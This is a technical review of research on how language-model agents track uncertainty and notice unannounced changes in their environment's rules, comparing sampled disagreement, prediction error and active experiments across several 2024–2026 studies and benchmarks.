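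In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) had an agent state its uncertainty in words. One model keeps a list of claims about the environment and gives each claim one of seven labels, from "confirmed" to "unknown". A second model uses the goal, the list and the latest observation to choose actions, without reading the full history. The researchers trained both models together on text adventures.

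With Qwen3-4B as the base model, the agent completed an average of 79.3% of tasks across three kinds of game, compared with 74.0% for the best trained agent without such a list. Allowing only "confirmed" and "unknown" lowered the average to 65.3%. The finer labels helped the agent act, but the completion rate doesn't measure whether they were accurate.

Singh and colleagues converted each label to a probability and computed the Brier score, the average squared difference between that probability and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). Lower scores are better. The score fell from 0.40 at the start of a task to 0.28 after 14 steps. This is still worse than the 0.25 from giving every claim a probability of 50%, although the paper describes the labels as better than that baseline.

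The score is hard to interpret because the conversion treats "unknown" as a probability of zero, so a true claim with that label gets the worst possible score of 1. Over the 14 steps, the share of "confirmed" claims rose from 21% to 52%, so some of the improvement may reflect less use of "unknown". Another language model judged which claims were true, adding its own errors. Training also rewarded the model for using a wide range of labels, so a cautious label may partly reflect the reward.

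In such an agent, the results of sampling depend on which step we repeat. If we repeat only the choice of action, the list stays fixed, so any false claim in it affects every sample. Repeating the step that writes the list would show which claims vary, and we could then score each claim with a SelfCheckGPT-style comparison. These samples would still share the previous list and any mistakes in it.

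### When activations hold more than the answers

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) compared language models' stated beliefs about hidden facts in games, such as an opponent's card or strategy, with beliefs decoded from their activations. The models were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b. The decoded beliefs were more accurate than the stated ones in four of five tasks. The exception was guessing a secret word, which required a different and probably weaker method of reading the activations.

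The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on examples with the true answers, while the models only answered a question. To check whether the probes were doing the inference themselves, Sobotka and colleagues trained equally simple predictors on the raw information in the prompt. These predictors came close to the probes only for the opponent's strategy, which can mostly be worked out by counting past moves. They did little better than chance on two harder quantities, so the activations seem to reflect some real inference by the models.

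If so, sampling can miss information the model has about its situation, much as it misses self-consistent factual errors that a probe can partly detect.

The models also often failed to act on the information they had. In repeated games with two actions per round, choosing the best response to the decoded belief about the opponent's strategy would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of games. The pattern was broadly the same for stated beliefs. Simple counting predicts the opponent's strategy nearly as well as the probes do, so this result is stronger evidence that the models failed to use easily available information than that they had worked out something subtle.

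A bias toward the label "A" caused part of the problem. The models often gave the best response a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled "A", but gave an equally good response labelled "B" a much lower probability. Ten sampled actions could therefore agree because of the label, regardless of what the model believed about its opponent. Newer models may do better. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between beliefs and actions largely closed in games with two actions but reappeared in games with three.

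## Does disagreement rise when the rules change?

A direct test would be to ask an agent many times how its environment works, change the rules without telling it, let it observe something the old rules didn't predict, and ask again. A literature search found no such experiment with a language-model agent, though one may exist. The available evidence is less direct and covers what agents report about the rules before and after a change, how they act when their assumptions fail, and how disagreement behaves in other kinds of model.

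### What an ideal agent would do

Even an ideal agent's disagreement would rise and then fall as it saw more evidence of a change. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) calculates what such an agent would believe in a text puzzle where each obstacle has a usual tool, such as a key for a chest. Each obstacle has a 5% chance of no longer following the usual rule. The agent's belief that the rule has changed rises to 21%, 57% and 87% after one, two and three failures of the usual tool. These figures fit a tool that fails one time in five even when the usual rule holds. The table uses that assumption to add a fourth failure, and also gives the entropy of each belief.

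| Failures so far | Belief that the rule has changed | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 21% | 0.51 |
| 2 | 57% | 0.68 |
| 3 | 87% | 0.39 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.13 |

Disagreement peaks after the second failure, and after the fourth it is lower than it was before the first. A study that sampled the agent's belief only at the start and after four failures would find that disagreement had fallen, even though the agent had responded perfectly.

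Disagreement shouldn't always rise when the rules change. Suppose exactly one of two levers opens a door, and the working lever never fails by chance. If the red lever stops working, a single failed pull proves that the blue one now works. An ideal agent sampled ten times would answer "red" every time before the change and "blue" every time after the failed pull, with an entropy of zero in both cases. If there were four other levers, each equally likely to be the new working one, its entropy after the failed pull would be ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. A test should therefore compare the most common answer before and after the change, as well as the spread of answers.

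### A number series that switches

The closest direct measurement in a language model comes from a much simpler setting. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, a long list of random numbers. The first 1,000 came from a normal distribution with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100. The mean then switched to 700 without notice. At each point, they measured the probability the model gave to every possible next number. Repeated samples at temperature 1 would follow these probabilities.

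The mean of the model's predictions moved quickly to 700 after the switch. Disagreement rose as the spread of the predictions widened, and the spread took about 300 tokens to return to its true value. We would expect some widening from a good predictor, because one that gave equal weight to the old and new means would predict numbers with a standard deviation of 224 instead of 100.

This shows that a language model's uncertainty can respond to a change in its input, but the task was easy. Each new number was direct evidence, and the new mean was four standard deviations from the old one. The model didn't have to choose what to observe or put a rule into words.

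*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently a model states the rule in a game where the rule never changes. The model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, such as "all odd". It guesses the rule, proposes three more numbers, learns whether they fit, and guesses again, for up to 45 turns. The researchers asked for the rule ten times from the same history and found 81.6% agreement. Some disagreement is therefore normal even when the rule stays the same, so a test of rule changes needs a control group with stable rules.

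The game also shows why an agent might never see the evidence it needs. With the standard instructions, 58% to 88% of the numbers the 11 models proposed fitted their current guess. An agent that tests its beliefs this way will keep pulling the red lever. It will find out if that lever stops working, but not if the blue one starts working too. In the second case, its history contains no trace of the change, so the change won't make its samples disagree more.

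### Reports before and after a drift

In *AdaExploreBench*, Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) asked agents about the rules before and after an unannounced change. In each of 256 episodes, the agent has a role such as production planner and handles 96 cases, choosing for each one of four actions that range from mild to strong. Each case lists eight numbers, only three of which affect which action is best. In one episode, for example, a strong intervention makes more sense when an order needs many more hours of labour and less when the production line is speeding up.

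The cases come in 12 batches. Before each batch, the agent can make up to 16 test cases and see how well every action would score on them. After each batch, the program removes the batch's cases and the agent's choices from the history but keeps the scores and the test cases, so the agent's own experiments are its main source of evidence.

The rules change after the fifth, sixth or seventh batch. One of the three relevant numbers stops mattering, a previously irrelevant number replaces it, and the effect of one of the other two reverses. The researchers warn the agent in the prompt that the rules may change, but not when. They ask it which numbers matter and in which direction just before the change and again at the end. The program keeps the answers out of the agent's later history.

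The differences between the two reports show which changes the agent has picked up. The change-recognition score is an F1 score that compares these differences with the three true changes (one number removed, one added and one reversed). It is high only if the agent reports most of the true changes and few false ones. The next column shows how often the two reports were identical, and the last shows how often the first report named exactly the right three numbers.

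| Model | Change recognition | Identical reports | Right numbers before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.7% | 12.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47.6% | 21.9% | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 44.5% | 29.4% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.9% | 54.2% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.8% | 29.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10.3% | 44.3% | 10.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 10.0% | 65.6% | 21.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.3% | 33.3% | 0.4% |

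Across all eight models, agents reported the same rules before and after the change in 36.3% of the 2,037 episodes with two usable reports. Because the rules had changed, at least one report in each identical pair was wrong. If each report was the agent's most probable answer, a vote over many samples would also have returned the same rules both times, so self-consistency would have selected a wrong set of rules at least once.

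Disagreement may still have risen. The researchers took one report each time, at temperature 0 where the service allowed it, so the reports don't show how probable the other answers were. If the old rules made up 95% of an agent's samples before the change and 55% afterwards, the two reports would be identical even though the agreement score had dropped by 0.40. Different reports are also hard to interpret. The researchers asked only once in episodes without a change, so we don't know how often two reports would differ anyway. The second report also came at least five batches after the change, and by then an ideal agent's disagreement might have risen and fallen again.

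Some agents had little to revise. Llama-3.1-8B included irrelevant numbers in nearly all its reports, both before and after the change, so its identical reports probably reflect poor learning more than a failure to revise what it had learned.

Others collected little evidence of the change. The clearest way to find out whether a rule still holds is to repeat an old test, but after the change Gemma-4-12B repeated an average of only 0.13 earlier test cases per episode, compared with 10 for Gemini. Within each model, episodes with more repeated tests tended to show better recognition of the change (a rank correlation of 0.37 overall). The agents' falling scores were a warning, however. On a scale where random choices get 0 and perfect ones 100, the six models that had learned something useful lost an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change, and none fully recovered by the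 end.

In one episode, GPT-6 Sol had good evidence that part of the rule had reversed but still reported the old direction. Before the change, a rising throughput trend on a production line favoured milder action, and afterwards it favoured stronger action. The agent tested two cases that differed only in this trend. The score for authorising overtime, the second-strongest action, was 0.12 in the case with the higher trend and −0.08 in the other, the opposite of what the old rule predicts. In its final report, the agent correctly named the number that had become relevant but still gave the old direction for the throughput trend. Mistakes like this were common. Across all models, the reports captured only 10.8% of the reversals, compared with 33.5% of the additions and removals.

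### Agents that meet the evidence and carry on

Agents also struggle to work out why a familiar approach has failed. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes AGNI, a system that takes a command-line task an agent has solved and breaks something the solution relied on, such as by making a directory read-only. The instructions stay the same, so the agent isn't told about the change. AGNI keeps a changed task only if the original solution fails and an adapted one succeeds.

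The researchers ran seven models five times on each version. On the largest of three task sets, with 140 pairs of tasks, the average success rate fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. It fell from 63.6% to 37.6% on the second and from 56.2% to 39.8% on the third. Telling the agents about the change in advance recovered 72% of the lost performance on the first set, so most of the difficulty was in finding out what had changed rather than coping with it.

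GPT-5.5 then judged how far each run on the changed tasks in the first set had got.

| Stage reached | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that something was different | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed the cause | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised its strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |

The two models recognised the problem equally often, but Grok-4.20 failed to diagnose it in about three in ten of those cases. Sampling might help most with these failures. If asked why it couldn't write to the directory, the agent might blame the permissions in some samples and a full disk in others, or it might give the same wrong explanation every time. The success rates and stages don't distinguish between these possibilities.

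In AGNI, the change is in place from the start of the run, so it contradicts what the agent expects from its training, not something it observed a few steps earlier. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the environment partway through. In each of its 227 tasks, the agent uses software tools for a job such as buying the cheapest flight, and a preset trigger disrupts its plan, for instance by changing the ticket prices. Many of these triggers alter the available tools or the state of the environment rather than its rules. Some make the task impossible, and then the agent has to say so.

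The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded on 35.4% of the tasks, averaged over three runs, though newer models may do better. Removing the triggers raised the scores of all four models that the researchers compared. Agents often stuck to the plan they had made before the change, calling the same tools with similar inputs instead of checking the new state. One kept trying a route that had become blocked. Agents also misread the evidence. For example, one mistook a regulatory restriction for a technical fault. Hui and colleagues identified these patterns by comparing successful and failed runs, but they give examples rather than counts, so it isn't clear how common each pattern is.

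Three models solved more tasks when they had more attempts at each one, so their repeated runs didn't all fail in the same way. Even with eight attempts, the best of them solved fewer than half the tasks.

Two other studies found similar persistence. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) gave older language models a card-sorting test from psychology, in which the player has to infer the sorting rule from feedback and the rule changes several times. The instructions warned that the rule would change, but the models were no less likely to sort by the old rule after longer exposure to the new one. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tested five newer models in a grid game whose conditions could shift every 25 steps. Some agents committed to an early theory of how the game worked and failed to adjust it, even though the game's log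 recorded notable events, including the shifts.

However, an agent repeating an action is weak evidence that its belief is fixed. After one failure in the puzzle with unreliable tools, an ideal agent still thinks there is a 79% chance that the usual rule holds, so it is sensible to try the same tool again. After four failures, retrying is no longer sensible. An agent that keeps retrying could be sure of the old rule, or it could be unsure and have no better idea. Sampling its beliefs could distinguish these cases when its actions alone can't.

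### Three predictors on a slippery floor

The most direct test of disagreement after a change in the rules comes from robotics and doesn't involve a language model. *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) studies a simulated robot that pushes a T-shaped block around a surface. A fixed image encoder turns each camera image into a set of numbers. A predictor then predicts the numbers for the next image from the last three images, the robot's actions, and its arm's position and speed.

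The researchers trained three such predictors with the same design on the same examples, varying the random starting point and the order of the examples. They compared disagreement, which is the spread of the three predictions, with two measures of error. Prediction error is the gap between the predicted and actual images, both expressed in the encoder's numbers. Physical error is the distance in pixels between the block's predicted and true positions.

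They ran 200 simulations twice, once normally and once with a change partway through. The table shows the factor by which the change multiplied each measure. The shove is an unexpected 80-pixel push to the block. For the shove, the measures are taken at the step when it happens, before the predictors have seen its effect.

| Change | Physical error | Prediction error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
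| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| More friction between robot and block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Shove | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

On the slippery floor, the predictions became much worse, but disagreement among the predictors fell. An alarm set to go off in 5% of unchanged runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. The shove couldn't have raised disagreement before it happened, but disagreement didn't rise afterwards either. Two steps later, when the predictors' input showed the displaced block, disagreement had fallen to 0.74 times its normal level. The largest rise, to 1.13 times the normal level, came from a change in the lighting, which had no effect on the physics.

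Under normal conditions, disagreement distinguished the worst quarter of one-step-ahead predictions from the rest with an AUROC of 0.80. It could be used to identify difficult situations under familiar rules, but not to detect that the rules had changed.

Khan and Šiljak traced the failure to training that left the predictors insensitive to how the block moves from one image to the next, which is where a slippery floor shows up. The evidence was available in the encoded images, because a separate classifier given the same ones distinguished slippery runs from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.77. However, the classifier may have relied partly on the different paths the blocks took rather than on how they slid.

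The researchers then replaced the two earlier images with copies of the latest one to remove all signs of motion. On the slippery floor, the block typically moved 46 pixels across the three images, but removing this motion changed the prediction error by less than 3%. Replacing the earlier images with ones from a different run raised the error by 6% to 65% and disagreement by 24% to 28%. The predictors therefore used what the earlier images showed, but not how the block had moved between them.

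The training data probably explains this. Friction was the same throughout it, and the block moved only while the robot was pushing it. The latest image and the robot's action were nearly enough to predict the next image, so the predictors could do well in training without using the block's motion. On the slippery floor, all three failed to use that motion and made similar mistakes. Khan and Šiljak argue that a more varied set of predictors wouldn't help if none of them used the motion, although they didn't test this.

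Their explanation accounts better for why disagreement didn't rise than for why it fell. Disagreement normally increased with the block's movement, and the block moved almost twice as far on the slippery floor, so we might have expected disagreement to rise for that reason alone.

Khan and Šiljak distinguish between covariate shift, in which a model meets unfamiliar inputs, and concept shift, in which familiar inputs lead to different outcomes. New lighting is a covariate shift, and a slippery floor is mainly a concept shift. Disagreement rose with unfamiliar images but not with unfamiliar physics. Rewiring the levers in a room is also a concept shift, because the room looks the same.

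The experiment used only one task and three predictors, each trained for about 5% as many steps as the published model it copied. The test that removed the block's motion gave the same result on the published model, so undertraining is unlikely to explain that part of the finding.

### From robot predictors to one language model

Samples from a language model have even more in common than the three predictors, since they share the model's weights as well as its history. If the model doesn't use the evidence that a rule has changed, none of the samples will reflect the change. GPT-6 Sol's report on the production line looks like an example, though a single report can't confirm it.

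But the two kinds of disagreement measure different things. Each robot predictor gives one prediction for a given input, so any spread comes from differences between the three trained models. That spread corresponds to the epistemic part of the entropy formula for several models, which is zero for a single language model. A language model's samples differ because they are drawn from its own distribution, which can widen when the evidence changes, as it did when the number series switched. We therefore can't use the fall in disagreement on the slippery floor to predict how a language model's samples would change.

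Language models also become less certain after surprising text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) added one token to a fixed piece of text and found that the model's uncertainty about the following token, measured as entropy, rose roughly linearly with how surprising the added token was. When an agent expects a door to open and reads that it stays shut, its next words should therefore become less predictable. This is encouraging, but the result concerns the next token rather than the answer to a question about the levers several steps later.

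Surprise can also come from wording alone. If a game that has always printed "The door opens" suddenly prints "The hinges groan and the way lies clear", the text is surprising but the rules are the same. A rise in disagreement after such a message would be a false alarm, like the one caused by the lighting. Conversely, an ordinary error message may be easy to predict and still be the first sign that a service has changed its rules.

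Language models also differ from the robot predictors in their training. The predictors were trained on data from only one level of friction, while language models were trained on text about broken tools, software updates and changed regulations. Language models are therefore more likely to have learned that a failure may mean the rules have changed, but the results from AGNI and *AdaExploreBench* suggest that they apply this knowledge unevenly.

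Khan and Šiljak's method of editing the input may carry over to language models better than their numerical results. We could take an agent's history, replace a failed pull of the red lever with a successful one, and sample answers to "Which lever opens the door?" with each version. If the answers are distributed the same way, the agent isn't using the failure, and disagreement among its answers can't reveal the change. A third version could describe the successful pull in unfamiliar words. If that raises disagreement as much as the failure does, the agent is reacting to the wording rather than the lever.

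## How can sampled beliefs be tested against what the agent observes?

An agent can test a belief by acting on it and seeing whether the result fits, which a model answering trivia from memory can't do. So besides checking whether its samples agree, the agent can treat each one as a prediction of the next observation or as a rule to test.

### Scoring a prediction

Suppose the red lever has always opened the door, and we ask an agent ten times how likely the door is to open on the next pull. All ten sampled answers are 0.95, and they would be the same if someone had secretly rewired the levers a minute earlier. If the agent then pulls the lever and the door opens, the surprise is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05 nats. If the door stays shut, the surprise is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0 nats.

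If the samples give different probabilities, we average them before taking the logarithm. Asking for probabilities is better than asking for a plain "open" or "closed". If all ten samples answer "open", "closed" has a share of zero, and observing a closed door gives infinite surprise. Adding one imaginary vote for each outcome avoids this by giving "closed" a probability of 1/12 and a surprise of 2.5 nats.

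A belief also implies how much surprise to expect. If the door really opens on 95% of pulls, the surprise averages 0.20 nats, which is the entropy of the prediction. If the lever no longer works, every pull produces 3.0 nats of surprise. Surprise that stays well above the entropy is therefore evidence that the belief is wrong, even when the samples agree. In Khan and Šiljak's robot simulations, prediction error doubled on the slippery floor while disagreement fell.

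Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that an agent should predict how the environment responds, because a model can be uncertain about its own outputs for reasons unrelated to the world. They suggest giving observations to one agent and withholding them from another. If the first agent's prediction error on new cases falls more than the second's, it has learned from the environment and not just relied on its training.

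Having a program compute the surprise is safer than relying on the agent to react to it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in agents' environments. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the agents found the solution in 79% to 81% of runs but used it in only 37% to 50% of cases.

### Chance failures and false alarms

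A lever that works 95% of the time will sometimes fail even when the rules haven't changed. Over 40 pulls, the chance of at least one failure is 87%, so an alarm that goes off at 3 nats of surprisal would give a false warning in most runs of that length.

As in the puzzle with unreliable tools, one failure seldom shows whether the rule has changed. Repeated failures are much stronger evidence, but only if chance failures are independent. A jammed door, for example, would cause several failures in a row even if the levers still worked as before.

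Noise causes another problem if the agent seeks out surprises to learn. If a lever opens the door at random on half of all pulls, every pull gives a surprise of 0.69 nats, however long the agent keeps trying, so the agent might never leave it. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. One remedy is to reward learning progress, meaning a fall in prediction error, so that the reward stops once there is nothing left to learn.

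*WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) compared these two rewards in a text game where plants need water to grow, small herbivores need a grown plant, and large herbivores need two. A small language model, Phi-3-mini, predicts the result of each action using a list of hypotheses in its prompt. The same model also proposes revised lists. The program always keeps a revision that makes the recent results more probable and sometimes keeps one that makes them less probable. For example, it accepts a drop of 2 nats in total log-probability about 14% of the time. A separate neural network learns to choose actions that earn a high reward.

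The table shows how much the hypotheses improved the predictions over the course of training. A score of 0 means they did not improve the predictions, and 1 means the predictions were perfect throughout.

| How the system chose its actions | Growing plants | Growing small herbivores | Growing large herbivores |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Reward for surprise | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
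| Reward for learning progress | −0.07 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Reward for learning progress, averaged by type of event | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Hand-written policy that matched the test | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Surprise was the best reward, but the game favoured it because the most important events also had the longest descriptions, which are harder to predict. Levy and colleagues don't expect the same pattern in more complex environments. Learning progress measured on single events was too noisy a reward, and the agent trained on it spent most of its time walking around.

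Lower surprise also didn't mean that the system had found the general rules. With the surprise reward, the model's top three predictions included the correct result of watering a plant 74% of the time. When the researchers reworded the game's messages, that figure fell to zero. Many of the hypotheses had just quoted examples from the log. WorldLLM works with one list of hypotheses at a time, so it uses prediction error but not disagreement.

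### Choosing an action that separates rival rules

A vague belief can be wrong without causing much surprise. If an agent believes that a lever works at random half the time, every result carries 0.69 nats of surprise, exactly as the belief predicts, even if the lever works every time. The agent can detect the mistake only by comparing the belief with another rule. After five successes in a row, the results are about 25 times as probable under a rule that gives success a probability of 0.95 as under the original belief.

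Sampling can supply different rules to test. Suppose an agent faces a shut door with two levers, and we ask it ten times how the levers work. It gives three different rules, with an entropy of 1.03 nats. The agent can test these rules by pulling either lever, and the door closes again before each test.

| | Samples | Pull only the red lever | Pull only the blue lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| The blue lever opens the door and the red one does nothing | 5 | closed | open |
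| Either lever opens the door | 3 | open | open |
| The door opens only if both are pulled together | 2 | closed | closed |
| Chance that the door opens | | 30% | 80% |
| Expected entropy after the test (nats) | | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Expected reduction (nats) | | 0.61 | 0.50 |

If the agent pulls the red lever and the door opens, only the second rule remains and the entropy is zero. If the door stays shut, the first and third rules remain, with probabilities of 5/7 and 2/7 and an entropy of 0.60. The door stays shut 70% of the time, so the expected entropy is 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.42. The same calculation for the blue lever gives 0.8 × 0.66 = 0.53. The red lever is therefore the better test, although the blue one is more likely to open the door.

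Pulling both levers together would not show the agent which of the three rules is right, since all three predict that the door will open. But if the agent's only goal is to leave the room, pulling both is the best action. A test is worth running only if its result could change a later decision.

When levers are unreliable, pulling the one with the more predictable result can be more informative. Suppose a pull that should open the door fails 20% of the time. The result then has an entropy of 0.65 nats for the blue lever and 0.55 for the red one. But more of the blue lever's uncertainty comes from chance, which the test can't remove, so pulling it is expected to reduce uncertainty about the rules by only 0.25 nats, compared with 0.40 for the red lever. This calculation uses the formula that separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty across several models, with rules in place of the models.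 Sampling explicit rules from one language model therefore lets us estimate epistemic uncertainty, which is zero by definition when we treat the model as a single predictor.

*Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) tested this approach on Zendo, a game in which the player builds scenes from coloured blocks to discover a hidden rule. GPT-4 Turbo proposed a pool of rules and some candidate scenes. A program chose the scene with the highest expected reduction in entropy, checked it against the hidden rule, and reweighted the proposed rules by how well they had predicted the result. The model then revised the rules that fitted worst. The system therefore uses disagreement between sampled rules to choose a test and prediction error to learn from it.

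After seven such experiments, the system scored an average of 6.55 out of 8 on new scenes, compared with 5.26 for human players. It scored 5.84 when the experiments were randomly built scenes and 4.72 when the language model chose them. Choosing the best of ten random scenes by expected reduction also gave 6.55. The language model was useful for proposing rules, but choosing experiments by calculation worked much better than letting the model choose them, though newer models may choose better.

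General curiosity may not be enough for an agent to tell the last few candidate rules apart. In simulations without a language model, *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) found that agents that sought information about states and parameters, but not about which model was right, still had two plausible hypotheses after 32 trials.

### When the true rule is not in any sample

The calculation leaves out any rule that nobody has proposed. Suppose the door really opens only if the red lever is pulled straight after the blue one. The agent pulls the red lever, then the blue one, and the door stays shut after each pull. Of the three sampled rules, only "both together" fits, so the entropy is zero and the question looks settled, even though that rule is false.

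Prediction error can reveal the mistake. The agent pulls both levers together, expecting the door to open, but it stays shut. No combination of the original three rules explains all the results unless some failures were due to chance, so the agent should sample new rules.

We can build this into the calculation by reserving some probability for "none of these". Suppose this option starts at 10% and gives every result a probability of one half, while the sampled rules allow a 5% chance that a pull fails when it should work. The probability of "none of these" is then 11% after the first two pulls and 55% after the third. The starting value and the one half are arbitrary, but without such an option the probabilities of the sampled rules always add up to 100%, however badly they all fit.

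An agent that samples only a few rules may also hold on to its first theory for too long. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to imitate how people learn. People who see the numbers 30, 31 and 33 tend to settle on "numbers around 30", and stick with it even when later examples such as 24, 21, 36 and 39 suggest multiples of three. The program did the same, and cutting its pool from 70 rules to 20 made it stick to early ideas more strongly, as people do when distracted.

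An agent can often test a rule without acting. In *Schema* (2026), the agent writes its rules as programs and checks them against its record of past interactions, so it can reject any rule that contradicts an old observation. It solved all 21 public games in DiG-bench, where the rules are hidden. But if the rules can change, a rule that is correct now may contradict old observations, so the agent has to work out which observations still apply.

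### A key that stops working

The EvoBelief system (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tracks the evidence for each rule. It predicts the result of an action and compares the prediction with what happens. If they differ, it forms hypotheses such as "if the agent holds the blue key, toggling the door opens it". It can keep several rival hypotheses and run experiments to distinguish between them, deciding in advance which results would count for or against each.

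In most tasks, a hypothesis can guide later decisions only after the system has confirmed it in at least two episodes with different objects. The surprising event that suggested the hypothesis doesn't count by itself, which is sensible because a hypothesis invented to explain an event will always fit that event.

The researchers tested EvoBelief in MiniGrid, a simple grid world, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the language model. The agent has 24 steps to unlock a door with one of three keys and lift a box in the next room. In each series of 40 episodes, the blue key works for the first 20 and the green key for the rest, and the agent isn't told about the change. The table compares EvoBelief with an otherwise similar agent that can't use learned rules.

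| Hidden rules | Fixed beliefs, before the switch | Fixed beliefs, after | EvoBelief, before | EvoBelief, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one key works | 48.3% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| Also, the box lifts only with the door shut and the agent's hands empty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 61.7% | 95.0% |
| Also, the door opens only on a second toggle with empty hands | 1.7% | 0.0% | 78.3% | 81.7% |

The last two tasks were each designed to require a step that language models don't predict, which partly explains the near-zero scores. The first task is a fairer comparison, and EvoBelief still did much better on it.

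In one series, the rule for the blue key failed in episodes 21 and 22. After the second failure, EvoBelief stopped counting the old evidence for the rule. The agent succeeded again in episode 24, and an experiment in episode 26 confirmed that the green key worked. Waiting for a second failure makes the system slower to adapt but less likely to discard a good rule because of one chance failure.

Across the last two tasks, EvoBelief solved 79.2% of 240 episodes when it could run active experiments, but only one episode (0.4%) when it couldn't, because the important rules never gained enough independent support. In another test, letting rules guide actions after a single confirmation made almost no difference (68.3% instead of 69.6%). But MiniGrid is deterministic, so one observation is more trustworthy there than it would be with unreliable levers. Wang and colleagues note that noisy environments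 would need statistical tests instead of fixed counts.

EvoBelief uses prediction error but not sampled disagreement. All its calls to the language model use temperature 0, and in MiniGrid ordinary code derives the hypotheses from the agent's record. It treats predictions as right or wrong without scoring their probabilities, so a failure that the agent thought 5% likely counts the same as one it thought 45% likely. It allows an experiment only if different results would lead to different next actions, and it does not compute an expected reduction in entropy.

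### Auditing what the agent has written down

*Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, PoS, in which the agent keeps a written description of the environment and a list of what it still has to learn or do. After each observation, the agent drafts an update, and a separate component called the Belief Sentinel checks the draft for internal contradictions, such as a microwave that is both open and closed, and for conflicts with the observations. The agent corrects the draft before using it. PoS uses neither sampled disagreement nor prediction error.

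PoS also checks for signs that the agent is stuck. Over a window of recent steps, it measures the share of questions or goals that are still open (P), the share of steps without progress (S), and how often the same situation recurs (R). It calculates 1 − P × max(S, R) for questions and for goals, and uses the lower result as a "health" score. If every goal is still open and four of the last five steps made no progress, the score is at most 0.2. When the score is too low, PoS changes the instructions, for example by forbidding an action that repeatedly has no effect.

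With Qwen3.7-Plus, PoS completed 88.8% of household tasks in ALFWorld, a text environment, compared with 62.7% for a simple agent that read the raw history. It completed 73.9% without the Sentinel's checks and 73.1% without the detection of stuck agents. On a set of medical diagnosis tasks, removing the checks lowered scores by less than one percentage point for all three models tested, perhaps because fewer facts change during a diagnosis. On a benchmark of software failures, PoS used about five times as many tokens as the simple agent, nearly half of them for the Sentinel.

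This kind of audit is a weaker test than a prediction. After the red lever fails, the agent might write, "The red lever opens the door, but it stuck this time." That is consistent with everything the agent has observed, so the Sentinel has no inconsistency to flag, and the agent can write the same thing after the next failure. Predictions made before each pull would have measured the growing evidence against the rule. The Sentinel also runs on the same language model as the agent, so both may miss the same errors.

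### Looking before planning

Some planners simply tell the model to gather information. *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (Fang and Ke, 2025) describes InfoSeeker, which prompts a language model to plan diagnostic actions, carries them out and summarises the results before planning the task. In one test, every command to a robot arm was off by a constant amount. With Gemini Flash 2.0, InfoSeeker reached the target in 80% of trials, compared with 6% for the best alternative. With GPT-4o, the figures were 22% and 12%, so the benefit depended heavily on the model.

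The diagnostic actions helped more than the warning that something might be wrong. In a block-stacking task with an unknown starting inventory, Fang and Ke gave InfoSeeker and the other planners the same description of the uncertainty. InfoSeeker succeeded in 62% of trials, while the other planners succeeded in 4% to 28%. Adding diagnostic actions to a basic planner raised its eventual success rate on this task from 42% to 82%. Summarising the results mainly saved time. InfoSeeker reached 72% in about half as many steps as the version without summaries.

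In InfoSeeker, the model itself decides what to test and whether the results are unexpected, and its summaries are sometimes misleading. InfoSeeker doesn't sample its beliefs repeatedly or score its predictions. GPT-4 Turbo chose experiments poorly in Zendo, so scoring several proposed tests by expected information might well improve a planner like InfoSeeker's.

*Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) uses a more explicit rule. The agent scores each belief by how much it needs checking, then checks the highest-scoring one if its score passes a threshold and the agent has checks left. Each check takes a step that could have gone towards the task. Afterwards, the agent treats that belief as fresh again. Scheduling checks by age can catch a change that has caused neither disagreement nor a failed prediction, such as a blue lever that started working while the agent was using the red one.

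### When disagreement is the better signal

Prediction error comes too late if the action can't be undone. Suppose one lever opens the door and the other locks it for good. The agent predicts that the red lever opens the door in seven of ten samples, and that it locks the door in the other three. If the agent pulls the red lever and the door locks, the surprise is −ln 0.3, or 1.2 nats, but the agent can no longer use that information to get out. The samples already disagreed before the pull, when the agent could still have inspected the wiring or asked someone. EvoBelief's live experiments have the same weakness, and Wang and colleagues suggest risk limits or human approval for tests that are costly or irreversible.

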